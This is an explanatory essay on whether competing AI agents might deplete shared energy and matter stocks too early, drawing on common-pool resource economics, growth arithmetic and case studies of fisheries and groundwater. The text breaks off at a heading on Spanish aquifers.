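# Could Competing AI Agents Use Up Energy and Matter Too Early?

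## What it would mean to use resources too early

A common pool is a resource that many can draw on, where whatever one user takes is gone for the others. Fisheries, aquifers and oil fields that lie under several owners' land are standard examples in economics. Each user has a reason to take more now than the group would choose, because the others can take whatever that user leaves. AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by acting over many steps, could one day compete for energy and matter that nobody owns, on Earth and perhaps beyond it, and face the same incentive on a much larger scale. The loss from such a race would depend on how much it used up and how valuable it would have been to save those resources.

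Suppose five AI agents run five companies' data centres from one tank of fuel, with no limit on how much each agent can draw. The fuel keeps indefinitely, and burning a litre next winter will earn far more than burning it today. A single manager of all five data centres would save most of the fuel for the winter. But if an agent choosing alone leaves a litre in the tank, one of the other four will most likely take it. So each agent burns fuel now on work of little value, and the tank is nearly empty by winter. This can happen even if none of the agents is malicious or short-sighted. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulates a similar situation, in which four language-model agents draw on one energy reserve, though that reserve partly refills itself.

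The fuel in the tank is a stock, an amount that its users can keep or use. Sunlight is a flow, which arrives at a certain rate and is lost if nobody captures it, so the worry about using resources too early is mostly about stocks. Depletion here means running a stock down faster than its users would jointly choose. A sole owner would also empty the tank eventually, but that would not count as depletion.

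Dissipation is the effort or resources that users spend on winning the race, which offset part or all of the prize's value. If each of the five companies buys a bigger pump to reach the fuel first, they spend more money without adding any fuel. The classic account is H. Scott Gordon's 1954 model of a fishery. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recount that, in this model, competition under open access eliminates the surplus that coordinated use would have preserved.

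The last term is the discount rate, which measures how much less an agent values a benefit for each year it is delayed. At a rate of 3%, a benefit of 103 next year is worth the same to the agent as 100 now. The discount factor is the number by which a benefit is multiplied for each year of delay, here 1/1.03, or about 0.97.

### A two-period example

Let N agents share a non-renewable stock of size 1 over two periods. In the first period, each agent takes as much as it chooses, and in the second, they split whatever is left equally. An agent that uses an amount x gets a benefit of ln x, the natural logarithm, so doubling its use adds the same benefit however much it already uses. Benefits in period two count d times as much as benefits in period one.

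Take joint planning first. Write C for the total that the agents use in period one. Each agent gets C/N now and (1 − C)/N later, so the best plan maximises

ln(C/N) + d · ln((1 − C)/N).

Using slightly more now adds benefit at the rate 1/C and reduces later benefit at the rate d/(1 − C). The two rates are equal under the best plan, so C = 1/(1 + d).

If each agent instead chooses separately, taking the others' use as given, it picks its own use c to maximise ln c + d · ln((1 − C)/N), where C includes c. Taking slightly more now adds benefit at the rate 1/c and reduces later benefit at the rate d/(1 − C), as before. Since the agents are alike, c = C/N, so the two rates are equal when N/C = d/(1 − C). The solution is C = N/(N + d).

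The extra N is the whole commons problem. An agent that holds back one unit goes without the full unit today and gets back only 1/N of it tomorrow. With d = 1, so that the agents do not discount at all, the results are these:

| Agents | Share used in period one | Loss from choosing separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (or joint planning) | 50% | none |
| 2 | 67% | 6% |
| 10 | 91% | 43% |
| 100 | 99% | 80% |

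The last column shows the share of the stock that the agents could throw away at the start and, by jointly planning how to use the rest, still do as well as they do by racing. This share does not rise in proportion to the middle column. Two agents use a third more in period one than they should, but this is equivalent to losing only 6% of the stock, because shifting some use between periods does little harm while both still get a fair amount. Ten agents leave almost nothing for the second period, so the harm is large.

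Suppose that whatever the agents save grows g-fold before period two. With logarithmic benefits, ln(gx) = ln g + ln x, so g drops out of every choice above. The agents use the same share in period one whether saving doubles the stock or multiplies it by a thousand. This is an odd way to model an agent that wants as much as it can get of something, such as computation. If benefit is instead proportional to the amount used, a joint planner saves everything when g times d exceeds 1. An agent acting on its own gets back only gd/N for each unit it saves, so ten agents will hold back only if gd exceeds ten and each expects the others to hold back too. With a fivefold gain and no discounting, they would use the whole stock in period one and end up with a fifth of what they could have had.

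The example is a simple relative of a well-known model in *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980), where two countries fish the same sea over endless seasons and each takes account of the other's catch. *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Alderborn and Marín-Solano, 2025) restates the model for any number of countries M. A stock y left in the sea grows to y to the power α by the next season, with α between 0 and 1 and the full stock set at 1. Each country's benefit is the logarithm of its catch, and δ is the discount factor from one season to the next. In the standard case, each country catches a fixed fraction of the stock every season. The total catch is M/(M + γ) of the stock if the countries choose separately and 1/(1 + γ) if they choose jointly, where γ = αδ/(1 − αδ).

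These are the two-period formulas with γ in place of d. As α approaches 1, the fish become a non-renewable resource and γ approaches δ/(1 − δ), the combined weight of all later periods. With δ = 0.95, that weight is 19. A joint planner then uses 5% of the remaining stock each period, two separate users take 9.5% between them, and ten take 34%. After twenty periods, the planner has 36% of the original stock left, two users have 14%, and ten have about 0.02%.

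Patience therefore slows the race without ending it, and adding users speeds it up. Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman (2012), in *Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource under Uncertainty*, describe this effect of adding users as the main finding of the literature on such games. They also show that random good and bad years for the fish do not change the catch rates in Levhari and Mirman's model. When there are so many users that each one's effect is negligible, no user can save the pool by changing only its own behaviour. *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (2025) treats this case in detail.

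The formula relies on logarithmic utility, which Alderborn and Marín-Solano call rather restrictive but keep because it makes the model solvable. Models of a shared exhaustible resource can also have many equilibria, meaning sets of strategies in which no user can gain by changing strategy alone. Long (2010), in *Dynamic Games in the Economics of Natural Resources*, reports one analysis with infinitely many equilibria, most but not all of which involve excessive exploitation. Users who meet repeatedly can also threaten to retaliate against anyone who takes too much, which *The Great Fish War: A Cooperative Solution* (1982) analyses with the theory of repeated games. The two-period example leaves no room for such threats because nothing follows period two, so it fits best where agents cannot watch or punish one another.

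### A sole owner, and an owner who may lose the stock

Resources are used too early if they are used sooner than a secure sole owner would use them. Long traces the formal analysis to Harold Hotelling, who in 1931 worked out how a mining firm should spread its extraction over time. If extraction costs nothing and the interest rate is 5%, an owner who sells a barrel of oil for $100 today can have $105 next year. An owner who expects next year's price to be $110 will therefore leave the barrel in the ground. Other owners reason likewise, so less oil reaches the market today and today's price rises. If they expect $102, they sell now and today's price falls. The adjustment stops when the price rises at the rate of interest, which is Hotelling's rule. (With extraction costs, the rule in its simplest form applies to the price minus the cost of extracting one more unit.) Actual mineral prices have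 not followed the rule very well, partly because technical progress keeps changing costs, but it is still true that an owner keeps a unit for as long as waiting earns more than the alternatives. The same reasoning applies to the joint plan in the two-period example, where the last unit is worth as much in period two, after discounting, as in period one.

If the owner faces a yearly chance h of losing the stock through theft, war or seizure, a benefit one year away arrives only with probability 1 − h, and it is also discounted at the ordinary rate r. Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, therefore multiply next year's value by (1 − h)/(1 + r). For small h and r, this is almost the same as discounting at r + h. With r = 3% and h = 2%, the equivalent discount rate is 5.1%. Because the effect compounds, a benefit fifty years away counts for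 23% of its face value at 3% alone, but only about 8% with the 2% risk included. The risk therefore makes a sensible owner act like an impatient one.

In a common pool, the risk of waiting comes from the rivals themselves. Under the rule of capture, oil belongs to whoever first brings it up, so an owner who waits may lose it to a neighbour's well. In the non-renewable game above, with ten users and δ = 0.95, each user sees the other nine take 31% of the remaining stock every period.

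Insecure ownership can also slow the use of a resource. Bohn and Deacon built an index of ownership risk from countries' types of government and political instability, weighted by how strongly each was associated with low investment, and compared it with the use of forests and oil. Riskier countries lost more forest, as the theory predicts, but they explored for oil and pumped it more slowly. Clearing a forest takes mainly labour, whereas an oil field needs a large investment before it produces any oil, and people are less willing to invest in equipment that somebody may seize. *Ownership Risk and the Use of Common-Pool Natural Resources* also describes the evidence as mixed, although the conventional view, dating from 1975, is that insecure ownership leads to overuse. Mining asteroids or building solar collectors in space would presumably need a lot of capital too, so insecure ownership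 could delay that kind of use as easily as hasten it.

### How close the limits are

None of this would matter much if the resources were too plentiful for anyone to use up, as they seem to be on a human scale. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, or about 19 terawatts (trillion watts) on average. The Sun gives off about 380 trillion terawatts, but sustained growth closes such gaps quickly.

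Humans use about 20 terawatts of power. The Sun's whole output is 380 trillion terawatts, about 19 trillion times as much, so human use would have to double only about 44 times to match it. At 3% growth a year, each doubling takes 23 years and all 44 take roughly 1,000. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) makes the same calculation and includes a case with growth of 15% a year, the recent rate for data centres' power demand, which shortens the time to about 200 years. If use doubled every year, it would take about 44 years.

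Growing use can exhaust a stock of fuel just as fast. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans hold enough deuterium, the heavy hydrogen that fusion reactors would burn, to meet present energy use for 25 billion years. If use grows at 3% a year, the same deuterium lasts about 680 years. Under steady growth, energy use in each doubling period roughly equals all earlier use combined, so even an enormous stock adds little time.

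One doubling a year is far faster than the 1.7% by which energy supply grew in 2025. The figure comes from estimates of how quickly an economy of robots and factories could copy itself without human labour. *The industrial explosion* argues that fully automated factories using current physical technology could replicate about once a year. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* gives a similar rate and adds that competition makes it hard for anyone to choose slow growth. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years.

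The arithmetic shows that a large supply of resources does not by itself protect against agents that keep growing, but it is not a forecast. Nobody has shown that any growth rate can last for 44 doublings, and on Earth waste heat would stop growth long before then. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that at 3% growth it would bring the planet's surface to the boiling point of water in about 330 years. Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, point out that energy growth has already slowed from the 7% that one early projection assumed to around 2%, and that it may fall to zero. They compare ten detailed scenarios for around the year 3000. Two use less energy than the world does today, and the one that uses the most needs about a billionth of the Sun's output.

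The resources at risk are stocks, such as the matter and fuel that a race would consume along the way. Catching all the Sun's light would not by itself deplete anything, since uncaught light is lost anyway. The loss is serious only if the race consumes a large share of the stocks, including what competitors use up trying to win, and if those resources would have been worth much more later. Suppose that value is proportional to the amount used, that the race consumes a share s of a stock the agents would jointly have saved, and that saving multiplies the stock's value by G. The race then destroys a fraction s × (1 − 1/G) of the possible value. Consuming 1% of the stock therefore destroys at most 1% of that value, even if a colder universe would make resources worth vastly more. If waiting would have added only 5%, consuming the entire stock destroys less than 5%. Consuming half the stock when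 waiting would have brought a tenfold gain destroys 45%.

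## Fisheries: the race to fish and the effect of secure shares

Unlike fuel in a tank, fish breed, so a fish stock lasts indefinitely if fishers take no more than each year's growth. Much of the economics of common pools began with fishing, and fisheries provide some of the best evidence on whether secure rights can stop a race for a shared resource.

### Gordon's model of open access

Gordon (1954) argued in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation in fishing happens because the sea yields no economic rent. Rent is the surplus left after paying for boats, fuel and labour, including what the crews could have earned elsewhere. A landowner can charge for access or turn people away, but nobody does this at sea, so new boats keep arriving as long as the average boat earns more than it costs. They stop when revenue equals cost,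 which leaves no surplus.

The textbook version of the model adds a growth curve for the fish. With X tonnes of fish in the sea, the stock grows each year by

r · X · (1 − X/K),

where K is the largest stock the sea can support and r is the growth rate when fish are scarce. This is logistic growth. A small stock adds little because few fish are breeding, and a stock near K adds little because food runs short. Growth peaks at half of K, where it equals rK/4. This peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that fishers can take every year without shrinking the stock.

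Suppose K is 100,000 tonnes and r is 0.4, so the maximum sustainable yield is 10,000 tonnes a year. Each boat catches 0.1% of the stock a year, costs $20,000 a year to run and sells its fish for $1,000 a tonne. With E boats, growth and catch balance when the stock is 100,000 × (1 − E/400) tonnes, and each boat then earns $100,000 × (1 − E/400) a year before costs. With 320 boats, each earns $20,000, just enough to cover its running cost.

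| | Boats | Stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Revenue | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole owner | 160 | 60,000 | 9,600 | $9.6m | $3.2m | $6.4m |
| Maximum sustainable yield | 200 | 50,000 | 10,000 | $10.0m | $4.0m | $6.0m |
| Open access | 320 | 20,000 | 6,400 | $6.4m | $6.4m | none |

Under open access, twice as many boats as a sole owner would use catch a third less fish. Of the $6.4 million lost, half is the value of the missing fish (depletion) and half is the cost of 160 unnecessary boats (dissipation). The last boat to enter earns $20,000 a year, but once the stock has adjusted, its entry lowers the whole fleet's revenue by about $60,000 because every other boat is fishing a thinner stock. A tonne of fish left in the sea at this point would add about 0.24 tonnes to the next year's growth, a 24% return on saving that no single boat owner can collect.

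In *The Fishery*, Scott (1955) examined the objectives of a sole owner. Such an owner stops adding boats when one more would bring in less than it costs, and keeps more fish in the sea than the maximum sustainable yield requires because plentiful fish are cheaper to catch. (Oil companies can get a similar result by running a shared field as one operation, which is called unitization.) If the owner discounts the future at 5% a year, the best stock in the example drops only from 60,000 tonnes to about 56,000. As the discount rate rises further, the best stock approaches the open-access level of 20,000 tonnes, so open access leaves the same stock as an owner with no interest in the future would. For a species that grows very slowly, even a patient owner might in theory do best by catching every fish and investing the money, but Costello et al. (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*,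 consider this rare in practice.

Under open access, only the cost of fishing keeps boats from catching the last 20,000 tonnes. If better technology cut the cost of a boat from $20,000 to $2,000, a sole owner's surplus would rise to $9.6 million. Under open access, boats would keep entering until only 2,000 tonnes of fish remained, and the yearly catch would fall from 6,400 tonnes to 784. Automation that made extraction much cheaper could therefore leave competing users with less than before.

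The problem is better known as the "tragedy of the commons", from ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that William Forster Lloyd made the same argument in lectures in the 1830s, and that Hardin did not mention Gordon or Scott. Hardin blamed people's freedom to act as they like in a world with limited capacity, and so recommended coercion. Karpoff (2021) considers this a conceptual mistake, since the earlier economists had traced the problem to users' inability to exclude one another. On their account, secure rights could end the race without anyone ordering users to hold back.

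### Alaska halibut: a race under a catch limit

A government can protect the fish by capping the total catch. In the example, a cap of 9,600 tonnes would hold the stock at 60,000. But if anyone may fish until the fleet reaches the cap, boats will still enter until revenue equals cost. If a boat costs $20,000 a year however briefly it fishes, 480 boats will enter and catch the year's limit in about four months. The cap prevents depletion and keeps the stock three times as large as under open access, but the surplus is again zero because it is dissipated in the cost of extra boats.

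Something similar happened to Pacific halibut, a large flatfish, off Alaska. A commission of the United States and Canada limited the yearly catch, but the number of boats kept growing. *Development of the Individual Fishing Quota Program for Sablefish and Halibut* (Pautzke and Oliver, 1997) reports that the season off Kodiak shrank from about 150 days in 1970 to less than 100 by the end of the decade. Eventually, the fleet was catching its limit in two or three 24-hour openings, according to Knapp's *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program*. In one of these "derbies", in June 1992, boats in the Gulf of Alaska landed about 27 million pounds of halibut, 60% of the area's limit for the year (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

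Missing one of these days could cost a crew half its halibut income for the year, so crews went out in dangerous weather. They also overloaded their boats, which sometimes sank, according to reporting for the Pulitzer Center. Arne Fuglvog, a fisherman from Petersburg, Alaska, recalled in PBS's *Management, Overfishing, & Alaskan Halibut* that crews set as much gear as possible and often could not recover all of it. The lost lines kept killing fish on the seabed. Processing plants received huge amounts of hurriedly handled fish at once and froze most of it, which lowered the price fishers got. Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski add in *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota* that the fleet sometimes exceeded the limit because officials struggled to manage such short openings. So the cap did not fully separate the two kinds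 of loss, and a fast enough race could still reduce the stock.

Limiting the number of boats proved difficult. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council, which recommends rules for federal waters off Alaska, voted in 1983 for a three-year freeze on new entrants, but the White House budget office opposed it. The office also noted that speculators had been entering the fishery because limits had been under discussion since 1978. Pautzke and Oliver describe this as a general problem. Once people expect a fishery to close to newcomers, they race to enter it and build up a record of past catches, hoping that it will entitle them to a valuable permit.

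In 1995, the United States gave halibut fishers individual fishing quotas. According to the North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota* (2016), people and firms qualified if they had owned or leased a boat that landed halibut or sablefish between 1988 and 1990, and their halibut share depended on their best five years of catches from 1984 to 1990. Each year, holders may catch a percentage of an area's limit equal to their percentage of that area's shares, so someone with 0.1% of the shares may catch 10,000 pounds when the limit is 10 million pounds. Other boats can no longer take this fish by arriving first, so the holder can wait for good weather or a good price.

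The season grew from a few days to eight months, running from 15 March to 15 November in 1995 (NOAA Fisheries, *Season Dates for Fishing under the Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program*, 2024). Knapp reports that the share of halibut sold fresh more than doubled and prices rose, while deaths and coastguard rescues fell sharply. By 2014, there were 73% fewer boats. Szymkowiak and colleagues caution that other things changed over those two decades, so not every trend is due to the quotas. The longer season and the end of the deadly rush are harder to attribute to other causes, because the quotas almost immediately removed the reason for short seasons and rushing.

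Secure shares do not protect a stock from every cause of decline. In 2025, Pulitzer Center's *Alaska Bottom Trawlers Face Renewed Scrutiny Amid Halibut Decline* reported that the halibut population was at or near its lowest on record. Trawlers fishing for other species also catch halibut by accident, and a halibut fisher's quota gives the fisher no control over those trawlers. A secure share also cannot prevent a decline caused by the fish's environment.

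### Evidence from many fisheries

The halibut quotas are a kind of catch share, a secure right to a set fraction of a fishery's permitted catch. To test whether such rights protect fish, Costello et al. collected catch records for 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. They identified 121 that had adopted individual transferable quotas, which holders can sell, by 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest recorded catch up to then. By that measure, about 27% of the world's fisheries were collapsed in 2003, and the rate among quota fisheries was about half the rate among the rest.

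Governments may have introduced quotas mainly where fisheries were already healthy, so Costello et al. checked their result in three ways. They looked only at ecosystems or groups of species in which some fisheries had quotas, matched quota fisheries with similar ones that lacked them, and compared individual fisheries with their own earlier records. The results were similar throughout. In the matched comparisons, collapse was about 7 percentage points less common under quotas, and each additional year under quotas lowered it by roughly another half a point. Collapse was becoming more common at about the same rate among the other fisheries, so quotas roughly cancelled the trend. The researchers estimate that only 9% of fisheries would have been in collapse by 2003 if all of them had switched to quotas in 1970.

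These numbers probably reflect the combined effect of quotas and catch limits more than the effect of secure shares alone. Quota fisheries have a scientifically set limit on the total catch, which many of the others presumably lacked, and in the model above a limit is enough to keep the stock high. Catches are also an imperfect guide to the number of fish, because they can fall when managers tighten a limit or buyers lose interest. Costello, Lynham and colleagues (2010) acknowledge in *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability* that later research has both supported and challenged the original result.

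The effect on racing is easier to isolate. In *Slowing the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith describe their 2017 study, in which they paired each of 39 US fisheries that adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that had not, and compared how their seasons changed. This should remove the effect of anything that influenced both alike, such as fuel prices. On average, catch shares lengthened the season and spread the catch more evenly across it. Some fisheries showed no clear change, partly because earlier rules had already lengthened their seasons.

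In a few fisheries, the season became shorter. Birkenbach (2018), in *More Value From the Same Fish*, reports that after New England adopted catch shares, cod fishing spread over more of the year while haddock fishing became more concentrated. She explains that many boats catch several species. Once they no longer have to race for the most valuable fish, they may take the cheaper ones early and leave time to catch the valuable ones when prices are best. She also found the pattern she expected in data from Norway. A shorter season for one species is therefore not always a sign of a race, so season length is an imperfect measure of waste.

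### Who receives the shares, and who leaves

Most objections to catch shares concern fairness. The halibut programme gave shares to people and firms with boats, based on their past catches, but not to crew members who had worked on those boats for years. Fishers who arrived later had to buy shares. The Alaska fleet had feared from the start that Seattle's older and larger operations would receive much of the quota. Szymkowiak and colleagues find that the programme created winners and losers between generations and between communities, and that some of the difficulties fell on remote villages. By 2014, the number of people and firms holding halibut shares had fallen by 44%.

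In the numerical example, going from open access to sole ownership removes half the boats, which creates the surplus but also eliminates jobs. In the model, the departing crews lose nothing because they were earning only what they could have earned elsewhere. In a small coastal town, there may be no other work.

To limit the harm, Alaska's council capped how much quota one holder could own, tied many small holdings into blocks that owners could not split up, and required most later buyers of quota to be on board when their fish was caught. These rules kept more small boats in the fishery but gave up some of the savings that a freer quota market would have allowed. The crews that stayed got a longer season and, in some respects, better conditions. Birkenbach and colleagues add that higher fish prices can benefit a whole fishing community, while the savings from having fewer boats may go only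 to those who remain.

Governments can also pay people to leave a fishery. On the US Pacific coast, a $46 million programme let owners of groundfish boats name their price for giving up fishing, and it retired more than a third of the fleet's capacity. Strabo, Reimer and Sanchirico (2026) find that the boats that stayed gained more in ports where more capacity had left. The gains from ending a race may therefore be large enough to compensate the losers, but catch shares alone do not ensure that anyone compensates them.

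### The state of the world's fish stocks

The latest assessment by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), published in June 2026, covers 2,665 fish stocks. Of these, 62.4% are at biologically sustainable levels and 37.6% are overfished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). The sustainable share was 64.5% two years earlier. Part of this drop comes from new methods and newly included stocks, according to *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026* (Wyke, 2026), but it is consistent with a long decline. The total wild catch has still stayed between 86 and 94 million tonnes a year since the late 1980s (FAO, *SOFIA 2026*, 2026).

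Large, productive stocks are more often sustainable than small ones, so sustainable stocks supply 72.6% of the assessed catch. All 15 Antarctic stocks that the FAO monitors are at sustainable levels, compared with 58 of 127 in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. Manuel Barange, who heads the FAO's fisheries division, told Mongabay that weak management is a bigger problem than illegal fishing. Valuable fish such as tuna attract money for research and enforcement, but managing a cheap species can cost more than a country can afford.

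These figures cover only depletion. A fishery run as a series of one-day derbies can count as sustainable even if the boats waste most of the fish's value, so the share of fisheries that lose value to racing could be well above 37.6%.

### Users who govern themselves

For small fisheries, Barange suggests cheaper arrangements in which fishers share the work of management. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that users can sometimes run a shared resource themselves for generations, without a private owner or direct government control. Her cases included pastures, forests, irrigation systems and fisheries.

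In the coastal fishery at Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers had fought, sometimes violently, over the best places to set their nets. In the 1970s, members of the local cooperative listed fishing sites spaced far enough apart that nets at one would not block fish from reaching the next. Each September, the fishers drew lots for a starting site, then moved to the next site each day, so everyone got a turn at the good spots. Anyone who found another boat at their site would object at once, which made the rule very easy to enforce. The rotation stopped the fighting over sites but did not limit the total catch, so it addressed dissipation more than depletion.

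By comparing arrangements that lasted with others that failed, Ostrom identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to share:

- The users know who may take from the resource and where its boundaries lie.
- The rules on taking suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
- Most of the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
- Monitors watch the resource and the users, and either answer to the users or are users themselves.
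- Penalties start small and grow for serious or repeated violations.
- Users have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
- The government respects the users' right to make their own rules.
- In a larger system, small groups manage their own parts within wider organisations.

*Private and Common Property Rights* (Ostrom, 2000) treats property as a bundle of separate rights, so a community can have the right to harvest a resource, manage it and exclude outsiders without being able to sell it. Community management of this kind is a different remedy from dividing the catch into tradable shares. Hardin's argument applies best where nobody can exclude anyone.

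Ostrom's conditions describe what successful groups had in common, and a group that meets them can still fail. Agreement also tends to be easier when there are few users and they have similar costs, goals and discount rates. This may not be true of AI agents, and researchers have begun to test how they manage simulated fisheries. Fishers who leave the same harbour every morning can watch one another far more easily than countries fishing the open ocean can. Those countries have still set up organisations to manage tuna jointly, and just over 91% of the tuna stocks that the FAO assessed are now at sustainable levels.

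## Groundwater: when a race to pump costs little and when it costs much

An aquifer is a layer of rock, sand or gravel that holds water underground. Rain and melting snow refill it, but usually so slowly that most of the water is in effect a fixed stock. Koundouri (2000) estimates in *Three approaches to measuring natural resource scarcity* that nature can replace less than 5% of groundwater each year. The best-known calculation in the economics of groundwater nevertheless found that farmers who share an aquifer lose almost nothing by racing to pump it, whereas fishers who race in an open fishery lose much more. Later studies of other aquifers found much larger losses, mostly for measurable reasons.

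### How pumping harms the neighbours

Pumping lowers the water table, the level below which the ground is saturated. Every other farmer above the aquifer then needs more energy to lift water from a greater depth. Under the rule of capture, a farmer who leaves water in the ground may also lose it to a neighbour. A full aquifer protects all its users against drought, and a farmer who draws it down does not compensate the others for the protection they lose.

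Some harm goes beyond the cost of water. Koundouri lists salt water flowing into the aquifer, streams losing the springs that feed them, and land sinking as the emptied ground collapses. Wells can also run dry, forcing their owners to deepen or abandon them.

### The Pecos basin

In 1980, the economists Gisser and Sánchez compared free pumping with the best possible plan for the Pecos basin, a dry farming area in New Mexico. In their model, as Koundouri sets it out, farmers who use an amount of water w in a year earn

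V(w) − C(H) · w,

where V(w) is what the water earns on the farm before pumping costs, H is the height of the water table, and C(H) is the cost of lifting one acre-foot to the surface. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot and is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The water table changes each year by

(R − (1 − a) · w) / (A · S),

where R is the yearly recharge, a is the share of pumped water that seeps back down, A is the aquifer's area, and S is its storativity, the fraction of its volume that yields water. A · S is therefore the amount of water in one foot of depth.

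Under free pumping, farmers pump until another acre-foot would cost as much to lift as it is worth in the field, and they ignore the effect on next year's water table. The best plan maximises the total of all future profits, discounted at 10% a year. The results, partly calculated here from the model's solution, are almost the same:

| | Free pumping | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping at the start (acre-feet a year) | 450,825 | 448,056 |
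| Fall in the water table after 100 years | 112 feet | 111 feet |
| Present value of all profits | $309,990,007 | $310,002,484 |

The best plan is worth only $12,477, or 0.004%, more than unrestricted pumping. Economists call this small difference the Gisser-Sánchez effect. Measuring and limiting the pumping would almost certainly cost more than the plan would gain.

The loss is much smaller than in Gordon's open fishery partly because only people who own land above the Pecos aquifer can pump its water, so newcomers cannot join the race. Martin (2011), in *Is the gain from a groundwater management policy insignificant?*, points out that the Gisser-Sánchez result holds for a fixed number of pumpers.

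### Why the loss was so small

The other reason is that each farmer does very little harm. Suppose an aquifer covers a million acres and has a storativity of 0.1, so one foot of depth holds 100,000 acre-feet. Farmers pump 500,000 acre-feet a year, recharge keeps the level roughly steady, and lifting an acre-foot by one more foot costs 10 cents. Pumping one extra acre-foot lowers the water table by a hundred-thousandth of a foot and permanently adds 50 cents a year to the farmers' combined bill. At a discount rate of 5%, the added cost has a present value of $10.

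Each farmer therefore pays $10 too little per acre-foot. Suppose a $10 charge would reduce pumping by 2%, or 10,000 acre-feet a year. After pumping costs, that water is worth between $0 and $10 per acre-foot to the farmers, or about $5 on average. Leaving it in the ground would avoid the $10 unpaid cost but lose that $5, for a net gain of about $5 per acre-foot. The race costs the farmers about $50,000 a year, which is 0.1% of their earnings from the water if those are $50 million a year.

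Suppose the aquifer holds a tenth as much water and everything else is the same. The unpaid cost rises to $100 an acre-foot, and if demand responds in proportion, charging for it would reduce pumping by 20%. The loss rises to about $5 million a year, or 10%. This is about a hundred times larger than before because the unpaid cost and the excess pumping each increase tenfold.

The same square appears in the Gisser-Sánchez model. Write k for the amount by which yearly water use falls when the price rises by a dollar, and c for the extra cost of lifting an acre-foot when the water table falls by a foot. Let

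m = k · c · (1 − a) / (A · S).

Under free pumping, the water table moves a fraction m of the way towards its final level each year. Under the best plan, the fraction is about m − m²/r, where r is the discount rate. In the Pecos basin m was 0.000617, so at a 10% discount rate the best plan's fraction was 0.000613. A large aquifer and demand for water that hardly responds to price both make m small, which brings the two fractions close together, and a high discount rate brings them closer.

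Slow movement of water underground can also limit the loss, though the model leaves this out. It treats the aquifer as a bathtub, in which the level falls equally everywhere as soon as anyone pumps. In a real aquifer, water may move sideways only a few metres a year. Koundouri explains that if neighbours pump at similar rates, little water flows between farms, so each farmer has something close to a private supply.

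Uncertainty about demand is another reason to be cautious about regulation. Koundouri describes a 1984 follow-up in which Allen and Gisser argued that a regulator who misjudged farmers' demand could easily do worse than free pumping. Even a small mistake would wipe out a possible gain of 0.004%.

### Small aquifers and aquifers that can run out

The model's Pecos aquifer has no bottom. Its water table would eventually settle about 1,900 feet below where it started, and the farmers could keep pumping all the way down. The model also assumes that demand for water never grows and that energy prices stay the same. Koundouri's survey collects estimates from later studies, which used different aquifers and sometimes different assumptions:

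| Aquifer | Discount rate | Gain from the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Pecos basin, New Mexico | 10% | 0.01% or less |
| Texas High Plains | 10% | 0.28% |
| Ogallala, southern part in Texas | 10% | 0.3% |
| Kern County, California | 5% | up to 10% |
| Yolo basin, California | 10% | 10% |
| Crow Creek Valley, Montana | 6% | 29% |

None of these figures subtracts the cost of running the plan. The aquifer in Crow Creek Valley is small and under pressure, so the cost of pumping rises unevenly as the pressure falls. The valley's land also varies in quality, which makes the best use of water differ more from its use under unrestricted pumping.

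The method used to limit pumping affects who benefits. Feinerman and Knapp (1983) find that farmers in Kern County would benefit from quotas but could lose heavily from a tax, because the tax revenue would be up to five times the gain from better management. Farmers may therefore have good reason to oppose a tax that would make the region as a whole richer.

Losses also grow when an aquifer can run out. In Koundouri's own simulations of the Kiti aquifer in Cyprus, management brings substantial gains because free pumping would exhaust the aquifer. She also describes a model in which pumping past some unknown level would ruin an aquifer for good. If users knew that level, they could safely pump more than the yearly recharge until they came close to it. Since they don't, the best plan is never to pump more than the recharge.

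### Wells that are close together

When a well pumps, the water table around it sinks into a cone, deepest at the well. A bathtub model spreads this drop evenly over the entire aquifer. *On the spatial nature of the groundwater pumping externality* (Brozović, Sunding and Zilberman, 2006) replaces this model with a standard engineering equation for how far the water falls at each distance from a well. In the confined part of the Roswell basin in New Mexico, the paper estimates that the harm to a well five miles away is 24 to 218 times what a bathtub model predicts. In the much smaller Crow Creek aquifer, the two methods give roughly the same result.

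These ratios describe the harm to one well at a given distance, so the total loss need not be hundreds of times larger. For the same amount of water pumped, a deeper drop in the water level near the well means a smaller drop farther away. If wells were spread evenly over the aquifer, the combined harm would be about the same as in the bathtub model. It is larger where wells are clustered, as irrigation wells often are. Brozović and colleagues leave the total loss to later research. Their earlier version concluded that bathtub models understate the harm, but the published version, Brozovic, Sunding and Zilberman (2010), concludes only that these models generally misestimate it.

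Closely spaced wells could also make the problem easier to solve. If most of the harm falls on a few neighbours, they have more reason to reach an agreement than thousands of farmers who each suffer a tiny loss. They would still need to check one another's pumping, which is difficult when the wells are on private land.

### Two aquifers in Spain

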